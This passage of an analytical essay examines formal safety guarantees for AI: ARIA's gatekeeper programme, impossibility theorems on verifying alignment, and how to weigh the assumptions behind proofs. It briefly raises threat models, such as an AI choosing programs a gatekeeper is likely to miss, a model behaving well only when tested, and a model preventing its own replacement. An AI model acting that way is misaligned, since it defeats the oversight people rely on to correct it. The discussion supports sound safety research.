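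Ammann's replies are convincing for power grids, where engineers can measure the relevant quantities and know roughly how they interact. They are less convincing for viruses. Defenders say it is enough to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require a model of the body. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover newly designed viruses, which are a large part of why people worry about AI and biology.

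The reply fails almost completely for models of people. One commenter on Ammann's replies asked how anyone would build a cautious but true model of human psychology. A model in which a person might do anything after reading a message is easy to build, but under that model no message is provably safe. A narrower model would have to exclude some reactions, and nobody knows which are safe to exclude.

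Ammann has a partial answer that avoids modelling the reader. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system's solution to a problem is correct and that no other solution exists. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence and no room for a hidden message. This works for some mathematical and engineering problems but not for writing an email.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, complained that advocates cite simple, closed settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. This criticism is fair for the proposals taken together, though Ammann says the approach won't solve every risk from AI and defends it only as worth serious investment.

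Dickson and Ammann also disagreed about whether AI would help in time. Ammann's optimism now looks justified for proofs about software, since Claude has written them for over a hundred libraries in weeks. But those proofs start from a precise description of a processor, and biologists have no comparable description of a cell.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, divided the work into three parts. The first would build languages for world models and software for checking proofs. The second would use advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train autonomous systems. The third would deploy such a system in critical infrastructure, controlled by a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps it within agreed limits.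 In April 2025, ARIA (2025) was inviting bids for the second, machine-learning part and still described the gatekeeper as the programme's aim.

The plan also had a political purpose, which was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA hoped to do this by showing that one worked in a real power grid or clinical trial. According to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

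ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. It had set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit to do this work, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would win the money.

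ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to the current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This undermines the case for a gatekeeper as protection for society, because a gatekeeper restrains only the systems that people choose to put behind it. If anyone can obtain an equally capable model without a gatekeeper, demonstrating one in a power grid doesn't reduce the danger from that model. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

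Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents. Groups of AI agents would produce verified software, chip designs and eventually control systems, each with a proof, while people would check the specifications and assumptions. The first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

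The new plan discusses one of Dickson's objections. Ammann acknowledges that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question, and lists this among the problems that need further work.

So far the results are mostly preparatory. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, several of the mathematical projects have ended, others are continuing, and funding for cybersecurity is still open. Two of the funded mathematicians, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system will settle into a stable state. Results like this could let engineers verify a large grid piece by piece. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supplies move, and is now developing applications with companies.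 ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper controlling an AI system in any of these settings. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Claims that remain untested

The central technical claim of the 2024 plan was that a gatekeeper could let a powerful, untrusted AI system do valuable work in the physical world while keeping the risk below a stated limit. The difficult parts were building a world model good enough to rely on and finding out how often the gatekeeper would block useful actions. In the slot-machine game, the most cautious guardrails blocked nearly all useful actions. Proving that a firewall is correct doesn't test the plan's claim, because a firewall has a fixed program and a precise specification, and the theorem about it is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

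ARIA expected safeguarded systems to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as energy, but whether they would be is also an open question. Interviews and models can identify promising uses, but we would need a working system to find out whether the savings exceed the cost of modelling, proof and monitoring.

It is also unknown whether a successful demonstration would have changed how companies and governments deploy AI. Before it had a demonstration to show them, ARIA concluded that agreement had become less likely.

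Ammann's plan still includes controllers with monitors and backups, once the tools are mature. If the programme or its successors reach that stage, a power grid would be a good first test, because engineers already know what a safe frequency is and would find out within seconds if the model was wrong.

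## Proofs that alignment cannot be verified

ARIA's gatekeeper was supposed to check an AI system's actions before they took effect. Some researchers cite theorems to argue that no such check can be fully reliable. Most of these theorems are correct, but like positive guarantees, they depend on definitions and assumptions, and people sometimes draw conclusions from them that don't follow.

### Rice's theorem

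In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's code, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite: D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, H's output about D is wrong in either case.

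In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no general method can recognize all the programs that add 1 to their input and reject all the others.

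The proof shows that a checker for such a property would solve the halting problem. Take the property "never outputs a password". To find out whether a program M halts on an input w:

1. Write a new program that runs M on w without showing any output, and then outputs a password.
2. Give the new program to the checker.
3. If the checker answers that it never outputs a password, M runs forever. Otherwise M halts.

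For other properties, only the last part of the new program changes. A program that runs forever without producing output either has the property or lacks it, and the new program should end by imitating some program for which the opposite is true.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) represents human values as a judge, a function that returns true if an output is acceptable for a given input. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. This is a semantic property that some programs have and others don't, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) makes the same argument about whether a company's AI agent stays within its refund limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and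 Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property.

### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, but it doesn't show that any particular program defeats every checker. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops clearly never outputs a password. Whether a program can crash is also undecidable in general, but Claude proved that the OSS-Verify programs never crash, after patching the faulty ones.

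In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) relies on several results of this kind but concedes that they describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita overlooks the distinction when concluding, in a corollary, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. One counterexample is a program that answers 20 to every question and whose answer goes up by one with each rewrite. The safety property is that the program always answers and never answers 13. This rewriting rule meets the theorem's conditions, because it can break the property by turning a program that answers 12 into one that answers 13. But a program that starts at 20 will never reach 13, so a one-line proof shows that it stays safe even though it never stops changing what it computes.

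A single program can still be very hard to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. A cautious operator can refuse to run it. The harder question for alignment, which Rice's theorem leaves open, is whether useful trained networks are more like this program or more like the one that prints "hello".

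### Do machines that halt solve the problem?

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build aligned systems from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. If a few basic components have a property, and certain ways of combining them preserve it, developers can build infinitely many systems that provably have it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Rice's theorem makes provably aligned AI impossible.

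The paper's title makes the stronger claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but halting alone is not enough. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and outputs a password if M has halted by then and "hello" otherwise. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if M runs forever, so deciding whether such programs are safe would again solve the halting problem.

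The argument works if the inputs also have a fixed length. With L bits of input, a verifier can run the model on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Melo and colleagues include this condition in their main example and acknowledge that the check is intractable. For an input of 125 characters, L is 1,000, so the verifier would have to run the model 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking every possible finite system is still undecidable, but a developer only needs to check the one being deployed.

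Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter that runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless answer whenever the judge rejects it. The judge then accepts everything the system outputs, whatever the model does. This is easy to prove because the judge alone determines which outputs pass, and they call defining the judge the main difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee covers single outputs and may fail when an agent calls the model in a loop. Großmann cites a cryptographic result by Ball and colleagues that a filter much weaker than a model cannot be relied on to make that model safe.

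### Two barriers to a certificate

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers what a verifier would have to give up. An ideal one would have three properties:

- **Soundness.** It never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness.** It certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability.** Its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that two separate barriers prevent any verifier from having all three.

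The semantic barrier comes from known results about computation. Rice's theorem applies to network designs that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not in this class, because their context windows and numerical precision are finite. For these models, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no method is both correct and fast for every network. Some networks may still be easy to verify, and developers can train them to be.

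The statistical barrier arises because a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might behave like an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that range can't tell them apart, so it has to reject both or certify both. With 99 tests, there is always an untested gap at least 0.01 wide. If the cut-off for alignment is in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject every aligned system whose threshold is in the lower half of the gap.

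This argument assumes that alignment depends on the whole range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can settle whether a system is aligned. Agarwal defends the assumption by pointing out that otherwise alignment would mean only passing the tests.

But the verifier could read θ and compare 0.04 with 0.05 in one step. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, while the proof only lets it run the system on chosen inputs. The statistical barrier therefore limits testing, but not methods that examine a network's parameters, as the verifiers for image classifiers do. Agarwal is also wrong that this barrier would remain if P equalled NP, because a verifier that reads the parameters could then check, quickly and without error, the properties Katz and colleagues studied. The conclusion that no verifier has all three properties still holds if P and NP differ, because the semantic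 barrier is enough to establish it.

Agarwal also describes the guarantees that remain possible when a designer gives up one property:

- **Without tractability,** exact solvers can verify moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers, though the worst cases take exponential time.
- **Without completeness,** a verifier can quickly certify a network on a limited region of inputs. The difficulty is knowing whether that region includes the inputs the system will receive in use.
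- **Without soundness,** testers can accept a small probability ε of certifying a misaligned system. Agarwal puts all current alignment evaluations in this group, and notes that nobody has a true measure of alignment from which to calculate ε.

In an experiment that illustrates the second option, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 for every point in a square. Interval arithmetic certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above. This mostly shows that the intervals were too wide, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theory. Dividing the square into smaller pieces would narrow the intervals, and an exact solver could easily handle such a small network. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false.

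### Rulebooks for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle's theorem is about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether to run them. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check.

Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open the safe. It is easy to certify that a program breaks this rule, because the certificate only has to state the step at which the program opens the safe. But no system of checkable certificates can cover every program that obeys the rule and none that break it. If one did, a verifier could run any program while searching for its certificate, and would eventually either see the safe open or find the certificate. The verifier could then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, by checking programs of the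 form "run M on w, then open the safe", which open the safe exactly when M halts on w.

For some other rules, the gatekeeper can't always confirm a violation either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one report is shorter than the other, the program may have stopped writing or may just be slow. The same problem arises with a rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

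For any correct rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program. The program is contrived, like the signature scheme that fails with every real hash function, and a gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing to run it.

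A time limit makes the rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program in a sandbox until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is never wrong needs roughly the whole time limit for some programs, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the set, but watching 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI system trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, since that system would deliberately choose programs that the gatekeeper is likely to miss.

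### A conclusion that outruns its theorem

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) concludes that AI alignment is founded on a "fundamental logical contradiction". One theorem offered in support concerns a system's error rate, the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely exactly when its m bits of input make the formula true. Verifying that the system's error rate is zero then means showing that the formula is always true, which is believed to be intractable in general.

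If the formula is false for even one input, the error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. The proof therefore works only for tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, as Yao states in the appendix. But in the discussion, Yao applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion, claiming that this "falls squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system".

This is backwards, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, and there are then at most 537 million inputs, so a computer can try them all. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply at that tolerance. If a system passes three billion tests on randomly chosen inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion. Running that many tests on a large model would be expensive, and the test inputs would have to be representative of those in use, but it involves no contradiction.

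Another of Yao's theorems shows that if exactly one function is safe, safe systems are an astronomically small fraction of all possible systems. But a rare function isn't necessarily hard to find. The safe function in the example always outputs 0, which anyone can program in one line.

Three months later, Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, concluded that any AI system able to solve alignment must itself be unaligned. Yao starts from the fact that flexible networks can represent badly behaved functions, but it doesn't follow that a particular trained network computes one. As evidence that useful networks do compute such functions, Yao cites the small image changes that fool classifiers, but a classifier's mistakes on altered photographs don't show that every system is misaligned.

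### Which demand to relax

An impossibility theorem is most useful to a designer who is about to attempt what it rules out. If a company advertises a scanner that approves every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always gives an answer, Rice's theorem shows that the claim is false, so nobody needs to test the product. The proof also shows which requirements conflict, so the designer can choose which one to relax. Pérez-Acle lists several systems already in use that relax one of them.

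| Demand relaxed | What the designer does instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every safe program | Run only programs with a proof of safety | eBPF, which checks programs that extend an operating system's kernel |
| Allow unlimited running time | Stop each program when its budget runs out | The fees that limit computation on Ethereum |
| Decide before the program runs | Block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it | A sandbox or runtime monitor |
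| Never make a mistake | Use a fast classifier and measure its errors | A trained model that predicts whether code is safe |

Designers can also restrict the programs themselves. *Intent-Driven Computing* attributes the difficulty to trying to govern programs written in a language that can express any computation. If an agent can only fill in a refund form that caps the amount, designers don't need a general theory of program behaviour to keep it within that limit.

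Pérez-Acle also suggests rewriting the rule. It is impossible to confirm by watching a program that it "never leaks data", but easy to confirm that it "publishes a signed record before acting", because nothing that happens later can undo the publication. The new rule is weaker, though. A program can publish an accurate record of the data it is about to leak, so someone still has to read the record in time to stop the leak.

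## How to weigh, state and rely on an alignment theorem

People deciding whether to deploy an AI system may have a theorem that would settle the question if several doubtful assumptions held, but they will rarely have one that settles it outright. The nine cases so far suggest which assumptions to doubt most.

| Case | What people proved | Weakest assumption | Failure | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
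| Fiat–Shamir | A cheating prover almost never succeeds | The hash function is a random oracle | False assumption | Theorists built contrived counterexamples, then attacked a commercial system |
| Loose reductions | Breaking the scheme would solve a hard problem | The problem is hard enough to absorb the tightness gap | Weak bound | Cryptographers put real key sizes into the formulas |
| OAEP and OCB2 | Attackers can't read messages or, with OCB2, forge them | The parts of the proof fit together | Proof error | Readers checked the proofs line by line |
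| Verified software and hardware | A program meets its specification, or never crashes | The hardware and the unverified code behave as modelled | Mostly implementation gaps and specification gaps | Testers and attackers worked at the edges of the proof |
| Certificates for networks | No small change to an image alters its label | The computer calculates with exact numbers | Specification gap, implementation gap | Researchers built images and networks that exploit rounding |
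| Debate | Correct answers earn the most reward at equilibrium | Training reaches the equilibrium | Proof error, weak bound and, in a small test, a false assumption | The theorists revised their theorem, and others trained small models |
| Shutdown and power-seeking | A machine unsure of its goal defers to people; most goals favour staying on | The machine always takes the best action | False assumption | Theorists worked through small examples |
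| Guaranteed Safe AI | A guardrail is very unlikely ever to underestimate the risk | One of its theories of the world is true | Weak bound | The designers tested the guardrail in a simple game |
| Impossibility proofs | No program can decide whether every program is aligned | The checker has to handle every program | Specification gap | Simple programs contradict the broader conclusions |

The trouble with OAEP, OCB2 and the first prover-estimator theorem came from mistakes in their proofs. In most of the other cases the theorem is still true, and the trouble came from something outside it, such as the fact that a real hash function has code or that a computer rounds numbers. A reader with limited time should therefore start with the definitions and assumptions. If no computer has checked the proof, someone also needs to read every line, because it may contain an error, as OCB2's did.

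What counts as a failure is different in the AI cases. Anyone could run the OCB2 forgery and see the recipient accept it, but nobody has yet relied on a theorem about debate, shutdown or guardrails to control an important system. The table therefore lists objections and small experiments for these theorems instead of accidents, and the lack of accidents is no evidence that they are reliable.

### The risk that the argument is wrong

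Suppose a theorem puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. This figure is correct only if the theorem applies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote the full calculation as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a theorem shows that the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million if its assumptions hold. If they hold with probability 0.9, and a disaster is 20% likely otherwise, the overall risk is at most 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2%. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the assumptions fail. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would leave the risk at about 2%, while raising the probability that the assumptions hold to 0.99 would cut it to about 0.2%.

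For a formal guarantee, A requires that the proof is correct, the property proved is the one people want, the assumptions hold, and the running system matches the model. Suppose the probabilities of these are 0.95, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, each given that the earlier ones hold. Then P(A) is about 0.86 and the risk is 2.8%. If checking the proof by computer raises the probability that the proof is correct to 0.999, the risk falls to 2.0%, and it would still be 1.9% if the proof were certain to be correct.

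A weak bound is easier to notice than the other four failures because it makes P(X | A) large, which anyone can see by calculating it. The others lower P(A), which no theorem contains. Ord and colleagues similarly divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and give examples of each going wrong. Their example of a faulty model is a 1954 American bomb test that physicists expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. The physicists understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

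Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a 1999 calculation that a new particle collider had less than two chances in a billion per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the risk it was supposed to bound.

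Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody could have observed any other outcome. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake did no harm.

Errors don't accumulate over the steps of a machine-checked proof. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. The steps that connect the theorem to a real system still rely on ordinary, fallible reasoning.

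P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate. The security proofs for OAEP and OCB2 were both flawed, but OAEP was still secure with RSA, while OCB2 was insecure. For an AI system, this number is the risk people would assign after learning that the theorem doesn't apply, so it depends on tests, monitoring and other safeguards. In the example, halving it halves the total risk, which tightening the theorem's bound can't do.

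Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. If someone offers a proof that a system will certainly resist shutdown, and the proof has a 50% chance of applying to trained systems, the probability of resistance is 50% plus half of what it would be without the proof.

### When a second theorem helps

One way to reduce P(not A) is to find another argument for the same conclusion. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much this helps. If each of two proofs rules out failure whenever its assumptions hold, the system can fail only when both sets of assumptions are false.

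Suppose, as before, that each theorem applies with probability 0.9 and that a disaster is 20% likely if neither does. Ignoring the one in a million, the risk depends on how much the assumptions overlap:

| Second theorem | Chance that neither theorem applies | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% |
| Independent assumptions | 1% | 0.2% |
| One shared assumption, 4% likely to be false | 4.4% | 0.9% |
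| All assumptions shared | 10% | 2% |

If theorems share an assumption that is 4% likely to be false, the risk stays at 0.8% or more however many theorems people add. Alignment theorems from the same research programme tend to share the assumption that worries people most. For example, the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator theorems both use a fixed judge, so having both doesn't protect against a judge who favours cheerful claims. Either theorem combines better with a proof about a sandbox, because that proof's assumptions are about processors and operating systems.

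Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent. If testers discover that their tests didn't resemble real use, they should suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways too, and trust the specification less. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. It found that for over a century, groups using different methods were too confident in the accuracy of their results.

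The arguments can also be arranged in sequence, so that each covers the case where the one before it is wrong. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, they first argued that any such black hole would evaporate. They then argued that one that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Finally, they argued that even a stable, neutral black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

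Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails. An alignment researcher could do the same by proving a containment theorem that assumes debate training has produced a dishonest model.

Testing can also support a proof. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a safety system passes all 4,603 test cases. If the tests are representative, this justifies 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses. In another example, with less testing, the tests alone justify 81% confidence in a claim and a proof alone justifies 90%. Together they justify 98.1%, provided that their assumptions are independent. But a single failed test of the right kind refutes a proof that the system never fails, so the proof no longer adds any confidence.

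A successful proof can make people less confident. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a proof to successful tests cut the remaining doubt to a third in one plausible example but increased it in others. Doubt can increase if wrong specifications tend to be easier to satisfy, because the successful proof is then some evidence that the specification is wrong. If the testers used the same specification to decide which outputs were correct, the test results also become weaker evidence. In an extreme case, an AI program proved a theorem by assuming 3ˣ = 5 for a natural number x. No such number exists, so the specification was contradictory and a proof was bound to exist.

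Where designers can choose what to prove, a small component is the best target. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two parts, either of which can prevent an accident. One is complicated and sometimes fails, while the other is simple enough that it may have no faults. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, explains that the chance of both failing is at most the complicated part's failure rate times the probability that the simple part has any faults. If the first is one in a thousand and the second is one in a hundred, the chance of both failing is at most one in 100,000, even if the same situations tend to be difficult for both.

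A verified off switch could serve as the simple component. It would have to stop the AI system without the system's help, and something would have to trigger it in time. The complicated component's failure rate is estimated from testing, so the estimate would be wrong for an AI system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

### Why experience with cryptography transfers poorly

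Cryptographers have relied on imperfect theorems for decades, mostly with good results. Alignment researchers can't expect the same results, because their field lacks four things that made them possible.

Cryptographers agree on many definitions. They still use the 1988 definition of a secure signature, so they can compare two schemes that meet it, and when someone finds an attack the definition leaves out, they know which schemes to check. Alignment theorists have proved that a machine waits for approval, that debaters agree with a hypothetical examination of all the arguments, and that an image keeps its label, but without an agreed definition of alignment, nobody can say which of these results is closest to it.

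Cryptographers also change their schemes to suit the proof. When the proof for full-domain-hash signatures was loose, they could add a random string to the scheme and get a tight proof. Alignment researchers can similarly change the rules of a debate or the code of a sandbox, but they have very little freedom to change the parameters of a large trained network to suit a proof. Developers can, however, train small networks to be easier to verify.

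People trust 2048-bit RSA keys mainly because many capable people have tried to factor large numbers and published how far they got. By comparison, hardly anyone has tested whether honest arguments are stable or whether training finds nearly the best strategy. A successful attack on either assumption may also be hard to recognize, because if nobody can check an answer, a false one looks just like a true one.

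Broken cryptography is fairly easy to replace, although replacing it doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Within three months of the first report of a flaw in the encryption scheme OCB2, ISO told people to stop using it, even though a small change would have repaired it. A company can withdraw an AI model too, but retraining one is expensive, and in the failure that people fear most, the model stops people from replacing it.

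Alignment researchers have one advantage over cryptographers, who must allow for any attacker who might exist. Developers can copy the system they are worried about, rerun it from the same starting point, and control everything it sees. This helps them look for evidence against an assumption, though they may still not know what to look for.

### What an abstract should contain

Most people who use a theorem will read only its abstract, and people who cite the abstract will shorten it further. MIRI warned in 2013 that the phrase "provably secure" misleads non-experts, for much the same reasons Koblitz and Menezes had given. It added that "provably friendly" AI would be worse, because specifying what a friendly AI should do involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the latter phrase.

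According to MIRI's slogan, "If we prove it correct, it might work", but without a proof it definitely wouldn't. The first half summarizes the cases in the table well, but the second is too strong as a general rule, since RSA-OAEP worked for years without a valid proof. MIRI meant it for far more complicated systems, though.

The cases suggest that an abstract should contain the following:

- **The kind of system the theorem covers, in the same sentence as the result.** People who cited Turner's theorem dropped the word "optimal" and applied it to trained systems.
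- **The property proved, and the property that readers are most likely to confuse it with.** The proof about Wi-Fi showed that the key stays secret, and users also needed the phone to install it only once.
- **Any assumption known to be false, and the one most likely to be.** For Fiat–Shamir, the random oracle is both.
- **The bound for at least one realistic size.** Anyone who had seen such a figure for the Blum–Blum–Shub generator would have known that the theorem guaranteed nothing at 768 bits.
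- **Which steps a computer has checked, and which nobody has proved.** VIPER's buyers never got this list.
- **What people would observe if the theorem didn't apply.** A grid operator can watch for a power loss larger than the model allows.

An abstract for the prover-estimator theorem might then include this:

> If training reaches an approximate equilibrium, a debater answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly, provided that each of our conditions on honest arguments fails for at most 1% of questions. We count an answer as wrong if it differs from the result of examining every argument with the same judge, who may be biased. We don't know how many important questions have arguments stable enough for the theorem to apply. With ten rounds, three subclaims per round and stability 1.5, our limit on the second debater's size is about 10¹³ times the length of the question, times an unknown constant.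 We show that such a debater exists but not how to train it.

This is much less exciting than "provably honest AI", but a developer could use it to decide what to test.

Authors also need to understand what they have proved, and readers can no longer assume that they do. According to *Explaining the New Policies* from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, AI tools let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, the main ideas of the proof, and why the problem matters. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the presenter must be a human author visible on screen, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk.

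A video like this would show whether an author understands the proof, but not whether they are right about what it means for real systems. For alignment theorems, it would be worth also asking the author to describe a system that satisfies every assumption and still does something terrible. Nayebi's machine, which would wait for a toddler's permission, is a good example. An author who can't think of one may not have looked for the specification gap.

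### Turning assumptions into claims

In a safety case, someone has to provide evidence for each assumption, even though a mathematician can assume anything. In the method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), developers record each doubt about an assumption inside the case as a defeater, along with what they did about it. How much confidence the case deserves depends on the doubts that remain.

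The debate theorem's stability condition shows what this would involve. If developers calculated their bound with a stability of 1.5, they could gather evidence for that value by taking questions with known answers, shifting the estimates for the subclaims by a few percentage points, and measuring how far the conclusion moves. After deployment they would need to repeat the test on the agent's new arguments, because the research questions will change.

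They would also need to decide in advance what to do if the figure rose. With ten rounds, an increase from 1.5 to 2 makes the limit on the second debater's size about 560 times larger, so a sensible rule would be to pause the agent until someone had recalculated everything that depends on the bound. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues does not yet have evidence that arguments are stable at all.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes that organizations track assumptions in this way and withdraw any claim whose assumptions fail. One of its measures is "invalidation latency", roughly how long a claim stays in force after something has undermined it. For OCB2 this was more than fourteen years, and for nearly all of that time nobody had noticed the flaw. For an AI agent that takes thousands of actions a day, even a few weeks could be too long.

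If a safety case needs all of its assumptions to hold, the evidence for each must be very strong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which all seven components had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they suspected would be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future. A complete safety case has many more components. The researchers suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, which helps for the same reason that a second theorem does, and bringing in outsiders to look for flaws.

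Some assumptions are known to be false, such as the random oracle assumption, which treats a hash function as random. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for such idealizations, and asks developers to show that each one is true enough for the decision at hand. The random oracle assumption has been true enough for ordinary signatures, but not for a system that proves statements about programs written by strangers.

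They would also have whoever approves a deployment write down what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. An executive who approves a system because "it has a proof" would fail these tests. The tests have been designed but not yet tried on anyone.

A theorem is more useful during a system's development than after it. The proofs about TLS 1.3 were most useful while the designers could still change the protocol, and a debate theorem would be most useful to people who are still choosing the training rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its development, whereas engineers in other industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

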